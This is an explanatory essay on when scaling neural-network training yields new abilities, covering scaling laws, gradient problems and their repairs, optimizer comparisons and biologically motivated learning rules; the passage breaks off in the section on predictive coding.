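# Necessary conditions for scaling training to yield new general capabilities

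## Three conditions for getting new abilities from larger training runs

Scaling, in machine learning, means increasing the size of a model, the data it learns from or the computation spent on it, while keeping the same training procedure. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have bet heavily on scaling since about 2020. There is good evidence that larger training runs produce models that predict text better, by amounts that engineers can forecast. The companies are also betting that larger runs will produce models that can do things smaller ones could not do at all. The usual example is GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI built it much as it had built GPT-2, but with 117 times as many parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3 from the same year, emphasizes the model's surprising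 ability to learn a new task from a few examples typed into its input, which nobody had designed it to do.

Three conditions must hold for a larger run of the same training procedure to produce an ability that no smaller run had. The procedure must keep working as it scales, the network must be able to represent the computations that the ability needs, and the ability must appear at a scale that somebody can afford. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

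### What a training run does

A language model is a neural network, which is in effect a very long calculation that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The calculation uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. During training, the network processes a large collection of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. A program called the optimizer then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the true next token more likely. The training procedure consists of the objective (here, predicting the next token), the data, the network's architecture (how its parts are connected), the optimizer, and settings such as the size of each shift.

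Engineers measure how well a model predicts the next token by its loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in seven.

Compute is the amount of calculation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. A common approximation for the total is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, a model DeepMind described in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

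### What the scaling law predicts

Chinchilla came out of a study of how best to spend a fixed amount of compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted their final losses with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on only D tokens. E, A, B, α and β come from the fit. Researchers call this kind of formula a scaling law.

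*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, trained several architectures on identical data and fixed both α and β at 0.22 to compare them. With that exponent, ten times the data multiplies the data term by 10^−0.22, or about 0.60. The fitted B for a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, is 94.9, so the data term is about 0.36 at 100 billion tokens, 0.22 at a trillion and 0.13 at ten trillion. Each tenfold increase adds ten times as much text as the one before but reduces the term by less. Halving the term requires about 23 times the data.

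These fits extrapolate fairly well. *Olmo Hybrid* fitted the formula to transformers of up to about one billion parameters and predicted a loss of 2.05 for a 32-billion-parameter model, whose actual loss was 2.02. However, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that this formula often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. Because the formula is a summary of measurements, it becomes less trustworthy the further a model is from the sizes that have been measured.

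Even for loss alone, "scale" refers to more than one quantity. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher on the same compute budget, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text.

### What a larger model learns that a smaller one misses

The formula does not include abilities, but it gives part of the answer to the opening question. The parameter term does not depend on D, so training on more text cannot reduce it. With the *Olmo Hybrid* coefficients for a transformer, the loss of a one-billion-parameter model stays at least about 0.75 above the floor E, however long it trains. A 100-billion-parameter model trained on two trillion tokens ends about 0.46 above the floor. If the formula holds at these sizes, the larger model has learned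 something about text that the smaller one would not learn from any amount of it.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, make this argument in general form and then ask what the something is. They first trained networks of different widths on an artificial mixture of 32 small numerical prediction tasks that appeared at very unequal frequencies. They proved that the best possible network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, where a feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the amount of error the feature removes on that task. A narrow network therefore leaves out rare tasks and tasks that need a great many features, while a wider network can learn more of them. The trained networks followed this prediction closely.

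That explains what a wide network has room for, but not how any network learns from a task that makes up 0.25 percent of its examples. To investigate this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for long stretches, up to 1,280 training steps in the run they describe most closely, and then supplied the missing examples all at once, keeping the overall frequency unchanged. The narrow networks learned a little of the task but lost it before the next batch arrived, because corrections for the common tasks overwrote it. The wide networks had already learned the common tasks well enough that those tasks produced only weak corrections, so they retained what they learned of the rare task and built on it with the next batch.

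The effect appears in real language models too. Huang and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks, a comparison and a form of addition. The tasks' frequency varied from about a thousand instances per batch to one instance every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when they were rarer. These models also answered correctly on pairs that had never appeared in training, so they had learned a rule rather than memorized the examples.

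These are three-token puzzles in fairly small models, and Huang and colleagues present their account as one part of the explanation, alongside what networks can represent and how efficiently they use data. Still, their account offers one concrete reason a bigger run can produce a new ability, which is that the task was already in the data but was too rare or too complicated for a smaller network to retain. A cheaper alternative is to put more of the rare task into the data.

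### Whether intelligence is one dial

These three conditions don't settle how far scaling can go. They come from an online argument over whether the success of language models meant that human-level AI was near. The skeptic in that argument agreed that scaling had made the models impressively general, but denied that this was much evidence that it would lead to human-level AI. The skeptic thought intelligence consists of functions that differ in kind. If planning over months, for instance, isn't just a better form of recall, then the scaling that improved recall might not produce planning.

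The reply shifted the focus from the model to its training procedure. Deep learning researchers write the procedure, and training produces the AI's functions. Natural selection, the corresponding procedure for human minds, has far fewer distinct functions than the minds it produced. So a simple procedure can produce many functions, and scaling is a way to get more of them from the same procedure.

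The doubter accepted nearly all of this, including that a simple procedure can find diverse functions, but still saw no proof that the current one will find every function that general intelligence needs. The defender described a possible route to those functions. Training on text strengthens quick, intuitive judgement. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, might assemble that judgement into deliberate reasoning. A model competent enough to work on AI training could then prepare data and exercises to fill its own remaining gaps. The doubter agreed that this was possible but saw little reason to expect it.

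The analogy with natural selection shows that some simple procedure, at some scale, got from cells to minds, which refutes the claim that distinct functions can never come from a single process. It does not show that next-token prediction and reinforcement learning are procedures of that kind, and selection had a few billion years and whole populations to work with. The defender argued only that one necessary condition holds: a model that writes out long chains of intermediate steps can probably represent what general intelligence requires, given the right weights. The defender expressly declined to predict that training would find those weights.

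### How each condition can fail while the others hold

Three invented cases show that the conditions are separate. In the first, a laboratory wants a 100-layer network to translate between two well-documented languages. Weights that can do this exist, and the run is cheap. But in this design the correcting signal halves at every layer as it travels back from the output, so almost none of it reaches the early layers, and adding layers makes the network worse. The training procedure fails to scale, so a larger run would waste money.

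Now suppose training goes smoothly at every size, but the network can process only the last thousand words, and the task is to name the culprit in a detective novel from a clue in the first chapter. As the network grows, its loss falls and it gets better at grammar, style and dialogue. But it never learns to name the culprit, though a network with a longer context window could with the same training budget. The obstacle is representation, because the smaller window prevents the network's answer from depending on the clue.

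Or suppose that the network could represent the ability and the loss falls exactly as forecast, but the ability appears only once the data term has dropped to a tenth of its present value. With β = 0.22, that takes about 35,000 times as much text, and nobody can afford a training run that large.

In the third condition, "reaching" an ability means that the affordable range includes sizes and amounts of data at which a network could learn it. If it meant that training at some affordable scale does produce the ability, the condition would contain the whole conclusion and make the other two redundant. All three conditions can therefore hold while training still fails to produce the ability. A network with room for long multiplication, and with plenty of worked examples in its text, may memorise the common products, guess the others from their first and last digits, and reach a fairly low loss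 without learning to multiply. Huang and colleagues measured part of this effect in narrow networks, which could represent all 32 tasks but did not learn the rare ones.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* lists doubts that a sceptic might have had before GPT-3, and most of them fall under the three conditions. The necessary text might not exist, or the models might be too small by many orders of magnitude; both are doubts about achievable scale. Abstraction might require an altogether different architecture. A model might also train well but learn only surface facts and nothing like reasoning, a doubt that falls under none of the three conditions. The essay concludes that GPT-3 answered all of these doubts. This is right for the abilities GPT-3 displayed, but the same doubts arise again for each further ability.

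### Five requirements from the engineer's side

An engineer responsible for a large run would divide these three conditions differently, into requirements for the objective, data, architecture, optimizer and infrastructure. The objective must not let the model score well by taking shortcuts. Next-token prediction meets this requirement well because a model can lower the loss only by predicting the actual text better. The data must contain a large supply of patterns that become rarer and harder but remain learnable. The architecture must be able to express the functions underlying the data, and its internal signals must stay numerically stable as it grows. The optimizer and its settings must keep lowering the loss at every size. The infrastructure, from chips to bug-free code, must handle the load.

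The data requirement is the easiest to overlook. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) illustrates it with biased coins whose chances of landing heads are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on. The pooled tosses show what looks like the power-law spectrum that researchers associate with scaling laws, yet there is almost nothing to learn from them beyond the bias of each coin. A general learner finds these biases very quickly, after which neither greater size nor more data will improve it, because what it still can't predict is noise.

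Most of the five requirements belong under the first condition, that the procedure keeps working. The architecture's numerical stability also belongs there, while its ability to express the right functions is the second condition. Infrastructure also affects the third condition, because it limits how large a run anyone can carry out. None of the other requirements addresses the third condition, which is reasonable for an engineer's purposes, since the five requirements keep the loss falling. Whether a falling loss brings the abilities people want depends on what the data contain, and in what proportion.

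Web text contains far more gossip and forum chatter than advanced mathematics, so a model trained on it will learn much of the chatter before extra size improves its mathematics much. Engineers therefore select and generate training data so that smaller models can learn the desired skills. Strictly speaking, this changes the training procedure rather than the scale, and it probably accounts for some of the progress that people credit to scale.

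### Weak and strong scaling hypotheses

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law when compute increases, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. The weak hypothesis is close to the first condition stated as a forecast. Someone could fully accept it but reject the strong hypothesis, for instance because they think the architecture cannot represent some ability, or that training will keep improving the model's predictions without it.

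*The Scaling Hypothesis* uses "strong" in a similar sense but "weak" in a different one. Its strong hypothesis is that once researchers have a scalable architecture, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour, because that becomes the easiest way to do well on all the data. Its weak hypothesis, which it attributes to DeepMind in 2020, is that researchers must discover the right algorithms one by one, rebuilding a mammalian brain module by module, and can then scale each module. This view concerns how to reach general intelligence and has little to do with loss curves.

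Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak hypothesis easy to test but uninteresting on its own. A flattening loss curve would refute it, but few people would care about the curve if it were unrelated to what models can do. The strong hypothesis matters more, but they argue that no result could refute it because its proponents do not state which abilities will appear or when. This fairly describes how people talked about GPT-3. Even *The Scaling Hypothesis* concedes that nobody was known to have predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's new abilities would arrive, or to be able to say what the next drop in loss would bring.

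The trouble comes largely from defining emergent abilities as unpredictable. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin take these abilities to be both sharp and hard to foresee, and a hypothesis about events that no one can foresee will naturally yield few predictions. (Some of the sharpness may come from the way testers score answers.) If unpredictability is dropped from the definition, the strong hypothesis can be tested one ability at a time, because a forecaster can say what model size, amount of data and budget a given task will require, and the forecast can turn out to be wrong. Even then, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue, there are no well-founded tests of cognitive ability in machines, so a correct forecast about a benchmark might still leave people arguing over which ability the model had acquired.

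## Why larger networks used to train worse

Until about 2006, the first of the three conditions did not hold when networks were made deeper. Networks with many layers were usually no better than networks with one or two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and were often worse. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* notes that researchers seldom published this result because it was negative. A deeper network can generally represent whatever a shallower one can, so the problem was in the training.

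### How an error signal travels back through the layers

Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would alter the loss. This effect is easy to compute for the last layer, whose weights act directly on the output, but a weight in the first layer affects the output only through every later layer. Backpropagation, the standard method, therefore works backward from the output. It first computes how a small change in each of the last layer's outputs would alter the loss. It uses that result to compute the effect of changing each of the layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, and repeats this step until it reaches the first layer. The resulting numbers are called the gradient, or error signal.

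Each conversion is a multiplication. Take a network with a single unit in each layer, where unit k computes

h_k = f(w_k · h_(k−1))

Here w_k is a weight and f is the activation function, a fixed curve that keeps the layers from reducing to a single linear formula. If the input rises by a tiny amount, the output changes by w_k · f′ times that amount, where f′ is the slope of the curve at the current input. So the error signal at the first unit is the signal at the last unit multiplied, for each layer in between, by that layer's w_k · f′. With many units per layer, each factor becomes a matrix, the Jacobian, which lists how strongly each output of a layer responds to each input. The error signal is then a list of numbers multiplied by a long product of these matrices.

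A product of many factors is usually very small or very large. If each of 100 layers multiplies the training signal by 0.9, about 0.00003 of it reaches the first layer, and the early layers hardly learn. If each layer multiplies it by 1.1, the signal grows about 14,000-fold, and a single update can move the weights to useless values. Researchers call these the vanishing and exploding gradient problems. With ten layers, the same factors give 0.35 and 2.6, which is manageable in training, so tests at that depth would have shown little sign of trouble.

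Most early networks made matters worse by using the logistic sigmoid as their activation function. The slope of this S-shaped curve is never more than 0.25, so with weights of 1, ten layers of sigmoids reduce the signal to less than a millionth of its original size.

### The same product across time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time, using the same weights at each step to update a fixed-size memory. To train one, engineers unroll it, treating a network that has read 100 words as a 100-layer network with identical layers. An error at the last word must travel back through 100 updates to affect how the network handles the first.

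Hochreiter, in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, found that neither larger weights nor a higher learning rate fixes vanishing gradients. With sigmoid units, the gradient is multiplied at each step by a factor that is below 1 unless the weight exceeds 4. But large weights push the units toward the flat ends of the sigmoid curve, where the slope is almost zero. The weights are the same at every step, so their gradient sums contributions from recent and distant inputs. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, multiplies both equally, so the recent inputs still dominate.

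Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the condition to a whole matrix. In a network without activation functions, it depends on the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix, which is roughly the factor by which each repeated application stretches a signal. Distant signals vanish if this is below 1 and can explode only if it is above 1. They also showed why exploding gradients disrupt training. If a single unit multiplies its state by w at each of 50 steps, starting from 1, the final state is w^50 and its sensitivity to w is 50w^49. That is about 0.3 at w = 0.9 and about 5,300 at w = 1.1. The loss therefore has a steep wall next to a nearly flat region, and an ordinary update at the wall lands far away. Their remedy, gradient clipping, shrinks any gradient whose overall size exceeds a threshold without changing its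 direction. Clipping is still standard, but it can't recover a signal that has vanished.

*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) gives a reason to doubt that a better-designed recurrent network could avoid vanishing gradients altogether. In the paper's task, the first few values of a sequence determine the answer and the rest are noise. One unit that feeds back into itself with a weight above 1 can solve it, because it has two stable states and can hold one bit of information indefinitely. Yet gradient descent often failed to find this solution in sequences of only 20 steps when the noise was strong or the starting weight was small, and longer sequences made success very rare.

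The cause is the memory's stability. The stored bit can survive noise only if small disturbances to the memory die away. But the gradient measures how such a disturbance affects the final output, so it dies away too. Bengio and colleagues proved that such a system cannot both store information robustly and learn efficiently by gradient descent. The one-unit network meets the second condition, since it can represent the answer, but fails the first.

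The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, avoids much of this problem with a memory cell. The network updates the cell by adding to its contents, so an error signal passing back through the cell keeps its size. Multiplicative gates keep irrelevant inputs out. Hochreiter compared the methods on strings whose last symbol repeats the first. At a gap of 100 steps, ordinary backpropagation through time never succeeded, while an LSTM with about the same number of weights succeeded in every trial, after about 5,000 training strings. On a harder version, the LSTM handled gaps of 1,000 steps.

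### Repairs that made depth usable

The first widely noticed fix for networks with many layers avoided the long product by training one layer at a time. In *A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets* (2006), Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh trained the first layer to model the data, the second to model the first layer's outputs, and so on. A slower procedure then adjusted all the weights together. Each layer could learn without a signal from the far end of the network, and the final stage started from sensible weights instead of random ones. Their network had three hidden layers and modeled images of handwritten digits.

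Layer-wise pretraining gave the network a better starting point, but carefully scaled random weights did the same with less computation. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and its weights are random numbers with a typical size of 0.01. Each unit adds up 1,000 products with random signs, so its total is about √1,000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.32 times the size of one input. After ten layers, the signal is a hundred-thousandth of its original size. If the typical weight is 1/√1,000 instead, the signal keeps its size, and roughly the same is true of the error signal passed backward. Researchers also replaced the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit, which turns negative inputs into zero and passes positive ones through unchanged, so its slope is 1 wherever the unit is active. Because about half the units are inactive, the initial weights need to be larger by a factor of √2.

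Good initial weights ensure that signals neither shrink nor grow too much at the start of training, but training then changes the weights. Normalization layers therefore rescale the signals inside the network throughout training. Batch normalization, for example, shifts and scales each unit's values to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread across the current batch of examples. By 2015, these measures had largely solved the vanishing gradient problem for networks with tens of layers.

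But deeper networks still trained worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain stacks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The 56-layer network made more errors, even on the pictures it had trained on, so the cause was not overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training data and then does badly on new examples. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a plain 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.5 percent, compared with 27.9 percent for an 18-layer one.

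A 56-layer network could have exactly the same error as a trained 20-layer network if it copied those 20 layers and its other 36 layers passed their input along unchanged. Gradient descent did not find this solution or anything as good. He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely explanation, because their plain networks used batch normalization and the gradients had healthy sizes when they checked. Training three times as long did not remove the problem. They guessed that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but left the cause open.

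Residual networks fixed this by making copying the default. A small group of layers computes a correction F(x) to its input x, and the group outputs x + F(x). To make the group copy its input, training only has to push the group's weights toward zero. Adding x also helps the error signal, because each group's Jacobian becomes the identity matrix plus a correction. The product of a hundred such matrices, when expanded, includes the identity as one term, so part of the error signal passes back unchanged.

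With these connections and no extra parameters, the 34-layer network's error on ImageNet fell to 25.0 percent, well below that of its 18-layer counterpart. Increasing the depth to 152 layers reduced the error further. On CIFAR-10, a network of 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1 percent, so depth no longer prevented training. But its error on new pictures was 7.9 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for a network of 110 layers. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, because the larger network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training pictures.

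Another repair is to adjust the training settings to the size of the network. The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one, and trying ten learning rates on the largest run is too expensive. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, each about 1 in size, and one optimizer step moves every weight by 0.001 in the helpful direction. The unit's output shifts by about 1 when n is 1,000 and by about 10 when n is 10,000, so the same learning rate changes the wider network's output much more. The maximal update parametrization, or muP, is a set of rules for initial weights and learning rates that keeps such shifts the same size at every width. For the weights between hidden layers, and with the optimizer Adam, it divides the learning rate by the width. Engineers can then find good settings on a small model and use these rules to carry them over to a large one.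 Scaling "the same training procedure" can therefore mean keeping the rules that produce the settings fixed, even though the best settings change with size.

### LSTMs and transformers at increasing compute

These repairs address procedures that get worse with size. Other procedures improve with size, but too slowly to be worth the money. In a transformer, each position reads directly from every earlier position, so the error signal between two words a thousand positions apart crosses only as many layers as the network has. In a recurrent network, it crosses a thousand updates, though an LSTM's memory cell helps preserve it. A recurrent network also has to fit everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. Both are reasons to expect LSTMs to fall behind transformers as models and texts grow.

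Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how far LSTMs fall behind transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 million to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text, with 40 training tokens per parameter. The LSTMs had a single layer, which did better than two layers at every size they tried. For each architecture, they tested eight learning rates at eleven widths on short runs, then fitted a curve that gave the best rate for any size. This method is similar to muP but empirical, and it makes the comparison fairer because an architecture with a badly chosen learning rate would appear to scale poorly.

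Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted the remainder as a power of compute:

| Model | Exponent | Fall in loss above the floor for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 19 percent |
| Transformer with early components | 0.089 | about 19 percent |
| One-layer LSTM | 0.067 | about 14 percent |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The fitted exponents imply that the gap roughly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. Extrapolating the curves to the compute budgets of 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, gives a gap of about 77 times, a little above earlier estimates of 20 to 60.

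The transformer with early components used an older activation function, normalization, learning-rate schedule and method of marking word positions. Reverting all four raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33 and hardly changed the slope. So most of the refinements since 2017 seem to have saved a constant fraction of compute, at least in small models, while the change of architecture saved a larger fraction as compute grew. Researchers can easily miss an innovation of that kind, because its benefit is smallest in the small experiments they can afford.

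These numbers are limited evidence because the models are very weak. A loss of 2.5 above the floor is 4.4 in total, so the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in 80. The LSTM also had a handicap that better engineering might reduce, because its error signal traveled back at most 32 tokens, while the transformer could draw on 128. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that there is very little research on scaling LSTMs and that more extensive tuning might improve their slope.

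The extrapolations are also fragile. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of 3,360, including a factor of 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. It is fairly certain that the gap widened in the tested range for this particular LSTM, but the figure of 77 is a rough guess and the later figures are even less certain.

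### Whether Adam made scaling possible

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves every weight in proportion to its gradient, using the same learning rate for all. Engineers usually add momentum, which averages the gradient over recent steps. Adam, an optimizer from 2014, also divides each weight's averaged gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Weights with consistently small gradients therefore still move at a useful pace.

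Gundlach and colleagues found that SGD with momentum needed 1.67 times as much compute as Adam to train a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, and that the two optimizers had nearly the same scaling exponent across the sizes they tested. A constant factor of 1.67 would not prevent scaling, whereas many people who train large models expect SGD to fail in a large run, even with momentum, and regard Adam as one of the inventions that made scaling possible. However, Gundlach and colleagues also found SGD less stable, and nearly impossible to scale with batches of more than 128 sequences.

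Batch size, the number of examples the optimizer averages over before each update, explains most of the disagreement. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a model of 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens with batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences. After careful tuning, SGD with momentum matched Adam at the smallest batch size and fell further behind as the batches grew. Larger batches mean fewer steps through the same text, so they also varied the number of steps. With enough steps, SGD caught up with Adam at larger batch sizes too. Larger batches help Adam make more progress per step, up to a point, but barely help SGD.

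Srećković and colleagues then trained a billion-parameter model for 850,000 steps on a single graphics card, and SGD beat Adam. Each batch held 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 16,384 tokens. This was also the size of the largest batch at which Gundlach and colleagues could scale SGD reliably (128 sequences of 128 tokens). GPT-3's batches were much larger, at 3.2 million tokens.

Large runs need large batches because thousands of chips can share the work of one batch, but steps must run one after another. At 16,384 tokens per step, Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would take about 85 million steps. The billion-parameter run took five days, so even if a model 70 times larger completed each step just as fast, training would take about 500 days.

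Both claims can be true. The evidence that SGD keeps pace with Adam comes from models of up to a billion parameters and batches of tens of thousands of tokens. The experience of SGD failing comes from large runs, which cannot use such small batches. If a scalable procedure must keep improving within practical limits on money and time, SGD with momentum probably does not qualify for large language models, though none of these studies tested it on a model with tens of billions of parameters.

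It is less clear why Adam copes better with large batches. One theory is that SGD is slow to reduce the loss on rare words, and another is that the attention mechanism of transformers is responsible. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, tested such theories on text, images, molecules and DNA. Adam kept its advantage on DNA sequences with a vocabulary of five nearly equally common symbols, so the advantage does not require rare words. Adam also kept its advantage on text when they replaced attention with convolution, a simpler operation. In a 50-million-parameter model with batches of 1,024 sequences, SGD's final loss was about 8 percent higher than Adam's with attention and 10 percent higher without it. But they found that the advantage does shift toward Adam as batches grow. The batch size at which Adam overtakes SGD is much larger for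 images than for text, which may be why SGD worked well for image recognition for so long.

### What still breaks in the largest networks

In 2026, engineers are still fixing flaws in the transformer, including one in its attention mechanism. Each position computes a score for every earlier position by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key, entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and turns them into shares of attention, so a position whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the share. To focus sharply, the network has to enlarge its queries and keys, and in a large model they can keep growing uncontrollably. Once one position has nearly all the attention, small changes in the scores have almost no effect, and the gradient through them vanishes. The numbers can also overflow in the low-precision arithmetic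 used to speed up training, which makes the loss jump suddenly.

The usual fix, query-key normalization, rescales each query and key to a standard length so that the attention scores cannot grow without limit. It barely lowers a small model's loss, so an engineer who tested it only on small models might leave it out. Zhang and colleagues routinely included it in their text and image transformers.

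The other fault comes from the residual connections. Every layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which tends to grow with depth. If each of 100 layers adds a vector of length 1, the stream ends up about 10 units long when the vectors point in unrelated directions and 100 units long when they all point the same way. In practice their directions partly agree. Most transformers normalize the stream before each layer reads it, so a late layer's input and output are of ordinary size, and the output changes the stream by perhaps a few percent. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" had already reported in 2015 that individual layers modify the signal less in deeper residual networks. The late layers could compensate by producing larger outputs, but this would require larger weights, and weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks weights a little at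 every step. The error signal weakens in the same way, since the normalization divides it by the length of the stream.

Researchers have proposed several fixes. One replaces the running total with a form of attention over the outputs of earlier layers, so that each layer draws mainly on the few it needs. This requires storing and rereading all of those outputs. Another keeps the total but controls the size and direction of each addition, so that late layers keep their share of influence. It is too early to tell how many more useful layers either will allow. For now, many designers make their models larger in ways other than adding layers. Meta's Llama 3 405B, from 2024, has 126 layers, while the more recent DeepSeek-V4 has 61.

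## Learning methods that worked only on small problems

Better initial weights, normalization and residual connections made backpropagation work in very deep networks. Other researchers have tried to replace backpropagation or to do without layered networks. Several of their methods did about as well as backpropagation on small tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits, but fell far behind on large ones. Some of these methods have advanced a long way since 2025, so the earlier failures are useful for judging how much a failure to scale proves.

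### Local substitutes for backpropagation

Backpropagation is probably not how brains learn. It sends errors down from layer to layer using the same weights that carried the signal up. Synapses transmit in only one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections whose strengths always matched the first. Researchers have proposed several substitutes that avoid this requirement. Many are local rules, in which each connection changes according to the activity of nearby neurons.

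Feedback alignment keeps the backward pass but changes the weights it uses. In symbols, one step of the ordinary backward pass is

δ_k = f′ · (Wᵀ δ_(k+1))

Here δ_k is the error signal at layer k, W is the table of weights between layer k and the layer above, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and f′ is the activation slope. Feedback alignment replaces Wᵀ with a fixed table of random numbers. The resulting signal is useless at first, but training changes the forward weights until the signal points, on average, within 90 degrees of the true error signal. A small step in such a direction still lowers the loss.

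Target propagation sends back desired activities instead of errors. A second set of connections learns to run each layer in reverse, guessing the layer's input from its output. Starting from the correct label, these learned inverses produce a target for every layer, and each layer adjusts its own weights to get closer to its target. Because the inverses are imperfect, a refinement called difference target propagation uses

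target_k = h_k + g(target_(k+1)) − g(h_(k+1))

where h_k is the layer's actual activity and g is the learned inverse. If the layer above has already reached its target, the last two terms cancel and layer k stays as it is, however bad g may be.

Both methods are harder to get right in a deeper network, because every extra layer adds either another random table that the forward weights must align with or another inverse that is slightly wrong. Target propagation also has trouble at the top of the network. The label "dog" is the same for every picture of a dog, so it contains very little information about what a thousand units in the layer below should have done for a particular picture.

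### Two tests on ImageNet in 2018

In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) tested both families on three image datasets: MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They chose network designs that suited target propagation and tuned the settings separately for each method. On MNIST, target propagation was slightly worse than backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, one version of difference target propagation roughly matched backpropagation in a fully connected network. Feedback alignment also did well on both datasets, except on CIFAR-10 in networks where each unit received input from only a small patch of the image.

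ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guessing is wrong 99.9 percent of the time. Difference target propagation was wrong at least 98.3 percent of the time and feedback alignment 93.1 percent, compared with 71.4 percent for backpropagation in the same network. Another variant, which sends the output error directly to every layer, needed so many feedback weights that it ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte graphics card. Bartunov and colleagues concluded that none of the algorithms they tested could effectively scale to large networks on ImageNet.

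Bartunov and colleagues thought it premature to conclude that target propagation could never work on ImageNet, because deeper networks might need more careful tuning and because researchers had spent years fitting network designs to backpropagation. Their network was also weak. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, apply the same weights at every position in the picture. Bartunov and colleagues did not share weights this way because they considered it biologically implausible, and this is partly why their network made so many errors even when trained with backpropagation.

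Xiao, Chen and colleagues replied the same year in *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* (2018). They used standard convolutional networks and added sign-symmetry, a method that the earlier test had left out. In this method, each feedback weight has the same sign as the corresponding forward weight but not the same size. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet pictures for which the network's first guess was wrong, and includes a result from 2026.

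| Method | Network | Error | Backpropagation, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference target propagation (2018) | Locally connected | 98.3 | 71.4 |
| Feedback alignment (2018) | Locally connected | 93.1 | 71.4 |
| Feedback alignment (2018) | ResNet-18 | 90.5 | 33.1 |
| Sign-symmetry (2018) | ResNet-18 | 37.9 | 33.1 |
| Equilibrium propagation (2026) | 10-layer convolutional | 33.8 | 32.4 |

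So the reply overturned the general pessimism but confirmed the result for feedback alignment, which did hardly better in a residual network where backpropagation did very well. When Xiao and colleagues used backpropagation for the last layer alone, the error of feedback alignment fell from 90.5 to 73.0 percent, so much of the trouble came from that layer. In a second network, AlexNet, sign-symmetry slightly beat backpropagation, with an error of 47.6 percent against 49.2. Sign-symmetry still requires the brain's forward and feedback connections to always agree in sign, though this is a milder demand than equal strength.

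### Networks that settle before they learn

Predictive coding comes from a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own activity and learns from the mistakes. In a predictive coding network, each layer's activity h_k can differ from the value f_k(h_(k−1)) that the layer below predicts for it. An energy adds up the mismatches:

E = ½ Σ ‖h_k − f_k(h_(k−1))‖²

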